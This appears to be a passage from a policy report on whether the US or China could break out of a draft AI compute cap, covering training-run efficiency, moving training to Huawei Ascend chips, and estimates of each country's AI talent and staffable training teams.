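Reflection trained Beam, its first large open model, on 6,144 GB300s, which are among Nvidia's fastest chips. The main training run took 21.9 days. It trained 23.4 billion active weights on 23.8 trillion tokens, using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the draft limit.

The run had 103 recoveries. The median time from a failure to the next completed step was 9.7 minutes, but the cluster then needed another 50 minutes to get back to 95 percent of its normal speed. In 19 cases it crashed again before reaching that speed. A typical return to near-normal speed therefore took about an hour. For most of the run, 73 percent of the time went into useful training. Before the last fifth of the steps, the engineers relaunched the job with all the fixes they had collected, such as better alert settings and stricter hardware checks, and the share rose to 92 percent.

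Utilisation averaged 18 percent. With these numbers the formula gives a run time of 20 days, close to the actual 21.9. The table compares Beam with the earlier runs and with the best and worst cases of the worked example.

| Run | Utilisation (u) | Share of time working (a) | u × a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, good engineering | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| Llama 3 405B | 41% | over 90% | about 37% |
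| DeepSeek-V3 | not separated | not separated | about 35% |
| Worked example, poor engineering | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Beam | 18% | 77% | 14% |

By this measure Reflection did slightly worse than the poor case. The comparison is unfair to its engineers in one respect, because a faster chip is harder to keep busy. At the run's normal speed, each GB300 did about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, more than Meta got from an H100. Still, the formula suggests that the run would have taken about 14 days if the team had avoided the slow restarts and had its final fixes from the start, so its lack of experience added roughly a week. Reflection could absorb that delay because it had more than 6,000 fast chips.

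### Are these engineers scarcer than researchers?

People sometimes argue that good infrastructure engineers are scarcer than good researchers. Pay and hiring figures would test this most directly, but the technical reports on these runs don't include them, and public figures that separate the two jobs are hard to find. The argument therefore relies on evidence about how people learn the work and where they go afterwards.

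A researcher can test many ideas on a small model at a university, but an infrastructure engineer needs a large cluster because some problems don't occur on a small one. In Meta's tests, setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. At Reflection, collecting the usual measurements from about 6,000 chips took 15 seconds per step until the engineers rewrote the software. Few employers have clusters of this size, so few people have had practice with these problems.

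Employers do seem to want engineers with this experience. Three names on the Salpekar and colleagues paper also appear among Beam's contributors, and two of the paper's authors list other start-ups as their employers. This is weak evidence that engineers are scarcer than researchers, because the matching names may belong to different people and researchers change jobs too.

A company can now get much of the skill without hiring for it, which counts against the claim. Arcee, an American start-up, trained its Trinity Large model on 2,048 B300s with free kernels and a modified version of TorchTitan, a free training program. Another company, Prime Intellect, managed the cluster, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Reflection's training software began as a copy of Nvidia's Megatron-LM, and its cloud providers repaired most of the power faults. When the latest attention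 kernel had a bug for the layer shape they had planned, Reflection's researchers switched to a better-supported shape and lost no quality. A team without kernel specialists can likewise design its model around existing kernels.

However, other teams don't always get the same results from free software as its authors do. Nvidia's engineers got 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second from each chip when they trained DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB300s, more than twice what Reflection achieved. They used 8-bit numbers, a different model and far fewer chips, so only part of that gap comes from skill. Arcee's chips were so new that early test versions of PyTorch, the standard AI programming library, did not fully support them, and later ones ran slowly. The team had to try one version after another until it found one that worked.

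Written advice also varies in quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sensible recovery procedure for a 512-GPU cluster and tells readers to expect a failure every four to eight hours. At the failure rate of Llama 3's training run, a cluster of that size would fail about once every four days. OPT-175B's training run failed about every eight hours on roughly twice as many chips, so the guide may be right for an unreliable cluster, but a newcomer can't easily tell whether theirs is one.

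There are probably very few people who can run 100,000 chips well, and fewer of them than capable researchers. For a few thousand chips, free software and cloud staff seem to make up for most of the shortage. The on-duty team can also be small. Reflection had two people on call at a time, in 24-hour shifts, which fits the eight people assumed in the low case.

How much a lack of these engineers would slow a breakout depends on the number of chips. In an open breakout with 10,000 chips of the kind in the worked example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 30 days with good engineering and 72 days with poor engineering. That six-week delay might matter if the other country were about to respond, but it would not stop the attempt.

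In a secret breakout, failures would matter less, because a small cluster fails less often. At Llama 3's failure rate, 1,000 H100s would fail about once every two days, and if each restart took an hour, only 2 percent of the time would be lost. Slow code would cause more delay. The hidden cluster would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 30 days at 40 percent utilisation, but would need about 59 days at 20 percent. A secret project therefore needs one or two people who can make the chips run fast more than it needs experts in recovering from failures.

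## What it takes to move training to a different chip

A state that loses its usual AI chips needs engineers as well as replacement chips, because much of the software that makes training fast works on only one make of chip. China is more vulnerable to this than the United States because Nvidia, Google and AMD are all American. If a treaty crisis ended sales of Nvidia chips to China, a Chinese project would have to rely on the ones it already had or move its training to Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend.

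### What engineers have to rebuild

Researchers usually describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, with commands like "multiply these two tables". Several layers of software turn those commands into operations a chip can run. A compiler translates code into the chip's own instructions, libraries supply ready-made kernels, and communication software moves results between chips. Other tools help engineers find slow steps and trace wrong numbers to their source. Nvidia has been developing its collection, CUDA, since 2007. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, and Google's TPUs rely on a compiler called XLA.

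| | Nvidia (CUDA) | Huawei (CANN) | Google (TPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual framework | PyTorch | PyTorch with an adapter, or Huawei's MindSpore | JAX |
| Language for custom kernels | CUDA C++ or PTX | AscendC | Pallas |
| Communication between chips | NCCL library | HCCL library | Compiler adds most of it |

A team can take its data, model design, training settings and saved weights to a different chip. Most PyTorch code also carries over to Ascend, while a move to TPUs often means rewriting it in JAX. Custom kernels do not carry over. The communication kernels that DeepSeek wrote partly in PTX, for example, cannot run on an Ascend chip. An AscendC kernel has two parts, one that plans the work on a CPU and one that runs on the accelerator, and an engineer has to keep them consistent.

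Working code can still be very slow. The Ascend 910C is strong at multiplying matrices but weaker at other arithmetic and at moving data, according to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a report from the state-owned company China Telecom. *SLAI T-Rex* describes how this slowed a team in Shenzhen that post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 910Cs. With the published recipe, utilisation was 11.67 percent. The engineers recorded more than 200,000 kernel launches in one training step, over nine-tenths of them for work other than matrix multiplication. They merged small kernels, rewrote slow ones and changed how they divided the model among the chips, which raised utilisation to 34.22 percent. One merged kernel took 0.17 seconds to do the work that had taken the original chain of small kernels 1.48 seconds.

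Some tuning done for the old chips also loses its value. DeepSeek needed its DualPipe schedule on the H800 to hide the traffic between experts, but that traffic made up only 14.5 percent of communication time on the Shenzhen team's Ascend cluster. A later version of DualPipe would also have needed more memory than the chips had to spare, so the team used an older schedule.

Number formats cause similar trouble. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stores most of its weights as 4-bit or 8-bit floating-point numbers. AMD's MI250 accelerators, which date from 2021, cannot calculate directly in those formats. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes custom kernels for running the model on them.

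Finally, engineers have to check that the new chips give the right answers. Two chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so small mismatches are normal and can hide a real bug. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE*, describe how China Telecom and Huawei look for one:

1. Train a tiny model on a single chip of each kind, with the same data and starting weights, and compare the errors.
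2. If they match, add chips, ways of dividing the work and model size until a difference appears.
3. Record the numbers inside both models at that point and find where they first diverge.

Before one run on thousands of chips, the model's error on the new hardware matched its error on the old at first, then drifted well away from it. The early match told the engineers the fault lay in how the weights changed afterwards. They traced it to weight decay, a rule that shrinks the weights slightly at each step, which the two frameworks applied differently. Someone who had never compared two platforms could easily have blamed the data or the learning rate.

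### Why serving is easier to move

Serving a finished model, also called inference, needs much less of this work. One copy runs on a small group of chips, and if it fails, the operator can restart it without losing weeks of progress. Serving also skips the backward pass, the step of training that computes how each weight should change. In the Shenzhen run, the slowest kernel was part of the backward pass. That kernel took 17 percent of the computing time, and the chips' arithmetic units were idle for about nine-tenths of that.

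The AMD engineers got V4-Flash to produce about 1,300 tokens a second for 64 simultaneous requests on only four accelerators. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that FlagOS, a free software collection from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, can adapt a new model to 12 kinds of chip within a day. News that a model "runs on" Chinese chips is therefore weak evidence that its developer could train the next one on them.

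Post-training is harder to move to a different chip than serving because it uses the backward pass, but easier than pre-training because it is shorter and starts from working weights. In early June 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips had post-trained V4-Pro (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). DeepSeek had released the model six weeks earlier.

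### DeepSeek's failed move and Huawei's Pangu

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, on Nvidia chips. Chinese regulators then encouraged it to switch to Huawei's Ascend chips, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. Huawei sent engineers to help with the next model, R2, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. The causes were unstable chips, slow links between them and immature software, according to a summary on Slashdot. After months of work, DeepSeek started again on Nvidia's H20s and kept Ascend for running the model.

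These accounts all go back to one *Financial Times* article from August 2025, which relied on three unnamed people. Data-labelling problems also delayed R2, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from the chips.

By then Huawei had already trained a model of similar size on its own Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (May 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion weights. Huawei's engineers first simulated about 10,000 designs to find one that suited Ascend, and the simulator's predictions came within about 11 percent of the measured times. They then raised utilisation from 18.9 percent on about 4,000 chips to 30.0 percent on about 6,000. At the final speed of 1.46 million tokens per second, training on ten trillion tokens takes 79 days. At the original utilisation, the same 6,000 chips would need about 126 days.

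The engineers could reuse much of this work. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that when they applied the same improvements to a smaller model, utilisation rose by 35 percent relative to its starting level.

Pangu suggests that Ascend chips were good enough for large-scale training in 2025 and that DeepSeek mainly lacked the software and experience to use them. However, Huawei had advantages that a customer lacks, since it could design the model to fit the chip and have its own staff fix the compiler. It also chose which results to publish, and companies seldom report failed runs.

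### What Chinese developers trained on in 2026

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. Within hours, Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 clusters could serve the model and that its chips had done part of V4-Flash's training, as Baptista reported for Reuters. DeepSeek did not say whether it had used Nvidia chips. Some reports allege that it trained V4 on thousands of smuggled Nvidia Blackwells, a claim Nvidia called "farfetched", according to TechCentral.ie. DeepSeek's engineers had worked with both makes of chip. The *DeepSeek-V4* report describes a kernel that overlaps communication between experts with computation, which they tested on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The company released only the CUDA version.

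As of mid-June, none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips, according to *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026). Several developers have since reported pre-training such models on Chinese chips.

| Model | Chips used for pre-training |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 (April 2026) | Undisclosed, with some Ascend for V4-Flash |
| Meituan LongCat-2.0 (June 2026) | A cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators |
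| China Telecom Xing 4 (November 2026) | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs |
| ByteDance Seed-OSS series (reported December 2026) | Chinese chips, number not given |
| DeepSeek V5 (planned) | Ascend |

The entries for LongCat-2.0 and Seed-OSS come from Chi and Xu, who write for the state-owned *Global Times* and give no utilisation figure for either model. The V5 entry comes from TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), which cites unnamed industry sources.

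The evidence for Xing 4 is better, because China Telecom published a technical report. The engineers chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which gave the chip's matrix unit larger multiplications and sped up training by about 10 percent. The model has 285 billion weights and uses 17 billion of them for each token, so its training would pass the draft limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after about ten trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Beam and even the small 801-30B were trained on more than that. So by late 2026 at least one Chinese company besides Huawei could probably exceed the draft limit on Chinese chips alone.

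### Where the engineers are

In the United States, the largest groups with this skill are probably at the chip companies. Nvidia's engineers develop CUDA and Megatron, Google's develop XLA and train Gemini on TPUs, and AMD's maintain ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA. Intel also has engineers with this skill, including the four who sped up training on the Aurora supercomputer. Some AI labs have practice with several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, uses Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

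The Chinese engineers who do this work are at Huawei, at smaller chip firms such as Cambricon and Hygon, and at AI developers. DeepSeek could draw on the experience of its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which had bought more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022 and was among China's leaders in data-centre engineering, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. That experience was with Nvidia chips, which may be one reason it did not prevent the R2 training run from failing.

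Companies rarely publish how many accelerator-software engineers they employ, so there is no reliable national total for either country. The TeleChat3 report lists 54 authors, 17 from Huawei and the rest from China Telecom, which gives a rough idea of what one project needs. Some of the 17 may have contributed only briefly.

Chipmakers' staff were involved in most of the Chinese cases. Huawei helped DeepSeek and China Telecom and led the team that post-trained V4-Pro. Even a modest image model, trained on 224 Hygon accelerators with AMD-compatible software, took "substantial software engineering" with the hardware company Sugon, according to *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026). Huawei's supply of experienced engineers may therefore limit how many Chinese developers can change chips at once. A government planning a breakout could get around this limit by assigning all of those engineers to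 one project.

### Signs that a move is going badly

An inspector with access to a project's records, or an analyst piecing together leaks, could look for several signs:

- **Repeated restarts.** Every large run stops sometimes, but a team in trouble keeps going back to the beginning or to much smaller tests.
- **Errors that differ between chips.** If the same model learns differently on the old and new hardware, the software probably still has a bug.
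- **Utilisation that stays low.** A low starting figure is normal on a new chip, as the Shenzhen team's 12 percent shows. Beam reached only 21 percent at its steady speed on Nvidia chips, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* records, so the trend matters more than the level.
- **A return to the old chips.** This is the clearest sign, and the one that gave away DeepSeek's trouble with R2.

### How long a move takes

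Huawei could serve V4 on the day of its release, but Reuters had reported in February that DeepSeek was giving Huawei early access. That access may also have helped the team that post-trained V4-Pro within six weeks. The R2 attempt lasted at most about seven months, from R1's release in January 2025 to the news of the failure in August, and produced no model. DeepSeek's reported plan to train V5 on Ascend came 15 months after that.

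These cases are too few for a firm estimate. My guess is that a team new to a chip would need six months to a year, with the chipmaker's help, before it could rely on the chip for a frontier training run. A team that had already trained a large model on the same chip might need only a few weeks to prepare to train another.

A team can shorten the delay by starting to train before it finishes tuning its code for speed. By the run-time formula, a run that takes 30 days at the Shenzhen team's final utilisation would take 88 days at its initial utilisation. If tuning takes 60 days, a team that tuned first would finish on day 90, while one that started training at once and switched to the faster code on day 60 would finish around day 70. This works only if the slow code is correct, so a team in a hurry should first check that the code computes correct results, then tune it for speed. AI agents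 may shorten both the checking and the tuning. In *ForgeTrain* (2026), they built training software for small models on both H100s and Ascend chips.

### Does China's practice give it an advantage?

Export controls have given Chinese engineers a reason to learn skills that most American labs don't need. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but that Chinese chips made up 41 percent of it in 2025. He also expected Huawei to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. The 950PR's design is closer to CUDA, which makes it easier for developers to switch from Nvidia, but engineers will probably have to redo some of their 910C kernels for it.

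In a breakout on Chinese chips, this practice could save China much of the six months to a year that a first move might take. It would not put China ahead of the United States, which could use the Nvidia chips and TPUs that its engineers already know. Chan identified the capacity to manufacture advanced chips as China's main near-term bottleneck, and a shortage of chips would limit a large open breakout however good the engineers were.

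Experience with Chinese chips would help most in a secret breakout, because the team has to stay small. If a project new to Ascend had to borrow as many Huawei engineers as appear on the TeleChat3 report, the team of 31 in the low case would grow to 48. A team drawn from China Telecom or Huawei might stay close to 31.

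## How to count the two countries' talent pools

Nobody keeps a public list of the people who can train a frontier model, so analysts count people who are easier to find. Some count authors at leading AI conferences, others count everyone who publishes on AI, and a few count the staff of labs that have completed a frontier training run. China leads the United States by about 1.2 to 1 among conference authors and by 3.6 to 1 among people who publish on AI. The two countries look about equal when analysts count lab staff, and this count is the best guide to how quickly either country could staff a breakout.

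### Authors at the leading conference

Most studies of elite AI talent look at who publishes at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a yearly meeting that accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. The latest study is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of its China centre. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors for its 2025 meeting. Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of these authors, or 40 percent, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026).

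The career data come from OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for submissions, where researchers enter their own histories. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI coding tools processed the data and people checked the results. A researcher's origin here means the country of their first degree, so a Chinese-origin researcher need not have been born in China or hold Chinese citizenship. The workplace shares in the table come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, which gives them to one decimal place.

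| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Working in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| First degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Retention rate for China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for each US-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |

The retention rate is the share of researchers originating in a country who work there. China's has risen but is still below South Korea's 77 percent and the United States' 89 percent. Europe's is 60 percent. Only 13 percent of the authors earned their first degree in the United States, so the country fills most of its research jobs with people who first studied elsewhere.

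Ma and Yang also report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures seem to cover whole careers, not just moves made during 2025. The number of people in the sample who work in the United States (about 3,500) minus the number who took their first degree there (about 1,300) is close to the reported gain, and the same subtraction for China gives roughly the reported loss. China can lose more researchers than it gains and still employ the most because it educates so many.

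The American pool may have grown even though its share fell. NeurIPS accepted 2.2 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, the number of authors working in the United States grew by about 60 percent, and the number in China more than tripled.

### How well the comparison over time holds up

The figures for 2022 come from the think tank MacroPolo, which ran the series until it closed in 2025. The first edition covered only 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, according to an earlier study of the same people by the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The 2022 edition also used a much smaller random sample than the new one. With 675 people, chance can easily move a share of 27 percent by three points in either direction. With 10,280 people, the margin is below one point. China's share of the workforce rose by more than 13 points, so chance is very unlikely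 to explain the increase.

A larger sample doesn't remove bias, however. Ma and Yang could trace only people whose full career history they could find. If authors in China fill in their profiles more often than authors elsewhere, China's share will be too high. Authors with two employers also complicate the count. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, analysed every paper accepted for the 2025 meeting and noted that many leading authors combine a university post with a job at a major AI lab. If each person is assigned to one workplace, the choice of workplace affects how many appear to work in industry.

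The meaning of "elite" has changed too. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treats NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20 percent of AI researchers. The conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, 2,671 in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025, so the group has about quadrupled in six years. Some of this growth comes from the field getting larger, but it is hard to know whether the average author is as strong as before.

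China also does less well when the count is limited to more elite researchers. MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers did about 9 percent of the most elite work at NeurIPS 2018 and about 25 percent of the work in the tier below. In 2022 the United States was still by far the leading workplace for the top 2 percent of researchers. China's position in that group has probably improved since, but we can't tell by how much from the overall shares for 2025.

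### Why other counts give different totals

The Economist made its own count of researchers at NeurIPS 2025. To study the authors' education, its journalists randomly sampled 600 papers by almost 4,000 researchers. For the national ranking, they counted 2,152 researchers in China and 1,810 in the United States. The figures for all countries total about 5,760, almost the number of accepted papers, so this ranking apparently counts one lead author per paper.

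| | Carnegie | The Economist |
|---|---|---|
| Working in China | 41% | about 37% |
| Working in the United States | 34% | about 32% |
| First degree from China | 57% | 51% |
| First degree from the United States | 13% | 12% |
| Retention rate for China | 69% | 68% |

Carnegie's shares and The Economist's lead authors both give China 1.19 researchers for every one in the United States. Everyone else makes up 25 percent of Carnegie's authors and about 31 percent of The Economist's. Counting lead authors gives a paper with twelve authors the same weight as a paper with two, which would affect the results if team sizes differ between countries. Missing career histories may explain the rest of the difference.

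China's lead is much larger in figures from Digital Science, a company that runs Dimensions, a database of publications from across the sciences. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) gives the company's total for China as 30,000 active AI researchers, based on data up to 2024. In November 2026, the Chinese news site Phoenix reported newer Digital Science totals of 51,000 for China and 14,000 for the United States (凤凰网, *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国*, 2026). China's total rose too fast, in little more than a year, to be explained by training new researchers alone, so the company may have changed its definition or its coverage.

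Digital Science counts a much broader group than NeurIPS authors, including people who publish in less selective venues and many students. The Economist reports that 47 percent of China's active researchers are students, compared with about 30 percent in the West. If those shares apply to the newer totals, China has about 27,000 researchers who are not students and the United States has about 10,000. China would then have about 2.8 times as many researchers as the United States, rather than 3.6 times.

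The American total also looks too low. Carnegie's share implies that about 8,800 of the NeurIPS 2025 authors work in the United States. If the country had only 14,000 active AI researchers, more than 60 percent of them would have had a paper at that one conference. Digital Science probably misses many people, particularly company researchers and engineers who rarely publish.

Choosing different publications can even reverse the ranking. A United Nations industrial development office and the data company Dongbi studied what they considered high-quality papers from 2015 to 2024. TMTPost's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025) presents the result as China catching up, with the United States still ahead. The United States may come out ahead partly because a ten-year period gives more weight to the time when it led.

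### From authors to a training team

Applying Carnegie's shares to all 25,677 NeurIPS authors gives about 10,400 people in China and 8,800 in the United States. The middle-case team for repeating a known recipe has 93 people. If any NeurIPS author could do the work, either country would need only about 1 percent of its authors, and China's extra 1,600 would make no difference.

Most of these authors would have to be taught how to do the work. NeurIPS papers cover a wide range of topics, and a researcher can write an excellent one about compressing a finished model after testing the idea on a few chips. Many have never used a cluster of thousands of chips or decided whether to restart a failing run. The engineers who keep a large cluster working may never write a conference paper.

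Frontier labs also publish less than universities. The Economist warns that American talent is increasingly concentrated in secretive labs, while Chinese researchers have strong reasons to present at NeurIPS. Chinese universities often require papers at top conferences for promotion, and Chinese companies that release their models openly are more willing to publish. When an American lab stops publishing, its researchers drop out of the count even though they haven't left the country.

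Google was the leading employer of NeurIPS authors in 2022, and Peking University has since taken its place. That may reflect growth in Beijing, less publishing by Google, or both. China's lead would disappear if American labs had about 1,600 unpublished researchers as good as the published ones. The largest labs could plausibly employ that many between them, although China has some unpublished researchers too.

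A strong publication record doesn't reliably identify people who can train a model. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* compares 211 DeepSeek contributors with 265 OpenAI researchers credited on the safety report for o1, a reasoning model. The OpenAI researchers averaged 4,403 citations each, and the DeepSeek contributors averaged a little over 1,000. The medians were much closer, at 338 and 249. A few famous researchers account for most of OpenAI's higher average, and DeepSeek trained competitive models without many people like them.

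Author counts become more useful the longer a compute cap lasts. After ten years, many experienced engineers would have retired or moved to other work, and a government planning a breakout would have to train people who are now students. China would then have more candidates. The Economist projects that top researchers based in China could outnumber those in the United States two to one by 2028 if the past decade's trend continues. Candidates would still need practice on large clusters, and the cap would prevent most of it.

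### Counting from the labs

A government that wanted to break out this year would start with organisations that have already trained large models. The list below uses a loose standard. It includes organisations that have a recent model near the frontier or have done a training run that probably exceeded the draft limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Some Chinese companies have released too little information to be sure whether they meet this standard.

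- **United States:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, plus the newer lab Reflection.
- **China:** DeepSeek, Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba, plus Meituan, China Telecom and Huawei.

Both lists could be longer. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also train large models, as do Tencent, Xiaomi and Zhipu.

Headcounts for these labs are hard to find because, as *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* points out, most frontier developers are private companies or parts of larger ones, and no law makes them publish the relevant data. The research group Epoch AI collects staff numbers from company statements and press reports, but warns that sources may count people differently. Its figure for Google covers mainly Google DeepMind, whereas its figure for OpenAI includes support staff whose counterparts at Google work in other divisions. The numbers also go out of date quickly at fast-growing companies.

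Even an accurate staff total would include many people who have nothing to do with training. Sales and related jobs made up 31 percent of Anthropic's open positions and 28 percent of OpenAI's when Epoch AI examined their job postings. Openings show where a company is growing, so the share among existing staff may be lower. Lists of people credited on a particular model are a better guide to who works on training, though an imperfect one.

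| Organisation | Model | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | 265 authors of the safety report |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 483, including marketing, design and leadership |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | 270 in research and engineering |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | more than 90 names from A to H |
| China Telecom | TeleChat3 | 37, plus 17 from Huawei |

If names from A to H make up about a third of Moonshot's list, the company credited around 270 people, about as many as DeepSeek. OpenAI's technical staff is probably larger, since 265 people signed a report on one model in 2024. This report has no comparable figures for the other labs, so the estimate below assumes that they resemble the labs that do publish.

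### How many teams each country could staff

The estimate models a large lab on DeepSeek, with 270 researchers and engineers. The 31 people who appear on all seven DeepSeek papers count as senior, as in the high case. A smaller lab has 93 people, 12 of them senior. The first four Chinese labs and the first five American ones count as large.

In the low case, a team needs 31 people, including 6 senior ones. A large lab has enough people for eight such teams but enough senior people for only five. In the middle case, a team needs 93 people, including 12 senior ones, and a large lab could staff two teams. In the high case, a team needs 270 people, and a large lab could staff one. A smaller lab could staff two low-case teams or one middle-case team.

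| | Large labs | Smaller labs | Low-case teams | Middle-case teams | High-case teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4 | 3 | 26 | 11 | 4 |
| United States | 5 | 1 | 27 | 11 | 5 |

The team columns are alternatives, since each one uses the same people. The two countries match closely partly because of the assumptions. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind are each twice the size of DeepSeek, for example, the United States could staff 17 middle-case teams. The totals also include everyone at a lab, whatever their nationality, and some of them might refuse to help or lose permission to work there.

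The number of senior people is the weakest part of the estimate, because someone can be listed on every DeepSeek paper without ever having led part of a large training run. If only a third of the people counted as senior qualify, a large lab would have about 10 and a smaller one 4, for a total of 52 in China and 54 in the United States. No lab could then staff a middle-case team by itself, but a government that combined people from rival companies could still form four such teams in either country.

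A shortage of senior infrastructure staff could limit the number of teams more than the total supply of senior people does. In the middle case, a team needs four senior people to run and maintain the cluster. If every lab had only enough of them for one team, China could staff seven teams and the United States six.

China's number would fall further if it included only organisations that have reportedly pre-trained a large model on Chinese chips. Those on the list are Huawei, ByteDance, Meituan and China Telecom, which together could staff five middle-case teams on the original assumptions. The evidence for ByteDance and Meituan comes from state media, and without them the number falls to two teams.

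A state needs only one team to break out, and it probably would not have enough spare chips for ten frontier training runs at once. On these numbers, either country could lose most of its experienced people and still staff an open attempt to repeat a known recipe. The surplus would help a secret project less, because the organisers could approach only people they trusted. If one senior person in ten were both trustworthy and willing to disappear from a normal job, China would have about 16 such people and the United States about 17. Each country could then staff two teams of the low-case size or one of the middle-case size.

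The labs differ more in their ability to break out beyond the frontier than the table suggests. According to the Carnegie Endowment's study, a Chinese open-weight model usually follows soon after an American lab releases a state-of-the-art model. People at the leading American labs therefore have more practice choosing experiments without a finished model to imitate. Contributor lists don't separate people with this practice from colleagues who scale up existing designs, so the number of teams that could do this work is unknown. It is probably well below 11 in each country, and lower in China.

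## How far American labs depend on researchers from China

The estimate of 11 middle-case teams for the United States includes everyone at American labs, regardless of nationality. Many of those people came from China. In a crisis, some of them might leave, and the American government might bar others from their work. Published figures for the share of staff from China range from 15 percent to two-thirds, depending on the lab and on who counts as being from China.

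### The counts for Meta and OpenAI

In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg named the first 11 researchers to join Meta's new Superintelligence Lab. All were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to a company memo described by Metz and Tan in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. Thorbecke (2025) found in *China Could Yet Trump the US in a Big Scramble* that eight of 12 Meta recruits had graduated from universities in mainland China. The two groups probably overlap a great deal, and both are so small that one person changes the share by eight or nine percentage points.

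A longer list of 44 names then appeared on X. The person who posted it said it came from an anonymous Meta employee, according to Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI*. The list described half the team as "from China" without defining the phrase.

The Economist's figure for OpenAI is much lower. The magazine found that 15 percent of the contributors to GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, as 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported. If that share applies to all 483 people credited on the model, about 72 of them had such a degree.

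| Group | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's first 11 hires | Born in China | 64% (7 of 11) |
| 12 Meta recruits | Graduated from a mainland Chinese university | 67% (8 of 12) |
| Meta's leaked list of 44 | "From China", undefined | 50% |
| GPT-5 contributors | Any degree from a Chinese university | 15% |
| Leading researchers at US institutions, 2022 | First degree from China | 38% |

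Part of the gap between Meta and OpenAI comes from the kinds of staff each list includes. Meta was hiring a few famous researchers at enormous cost, while OpenAI's credits include people in marketing, design and leadership. If a quarter of the 483 had jobs like these and none of them had studied in China, 20 percent of the rest would have studied there. The definitions also differ, since the GPT-5 figure leaves out anyone who was born in China but took every degree in America. The two figures may also count some of the same people, because 40 percent of those on Meta's leaked list came from OpenAI.

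Nobody has published comparable figures for Google, Anthropic, xAI or Nvidia. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* says that company-level figures are not public, but that the main labs have all recruited heavily abroad. In a rough count of founders by birthplace, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, found that 25 of 42 leading American AI companies had at least one immigrant founder. Eight of the founders came from China and nine from India, according to Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025). Most of the 42 companies are start-ups, so the count is weak evidence about the staff of the largest labs.

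### How the definition changes the share

Whether a researcher counts as Chinese can depend on whether the definition uses birthplace or first degree. Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded the start-up World Labs, grew up in Sichuan and studied at Princeton, so she counts by birthplace but not by first degree. Kaiming He, who led the most cited paper of this century and now divides his time between MIT and Google DeepMind, took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so he counts under both. One cannot tell a person's current citizenship from birthplace or first degree.

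The 38 percent in the table comes from the MacroPolo data and includes universities. In the same group, 37 percent took their first degree in the United States, according to *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* by ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank. Three years earlier, Americans had been ahead by 31 percent to 27. The Carnegie figures for 2025 give only an upper limit on the Chinese-origin share. About 1,800 of the Chinese-origin authors in that sample worked outside China, and about 3,500 authors of any origin worked in the United States. If all 1,800 had been in the United States, they would have made up 52 percent of authors there, but some were certainly in other countries.

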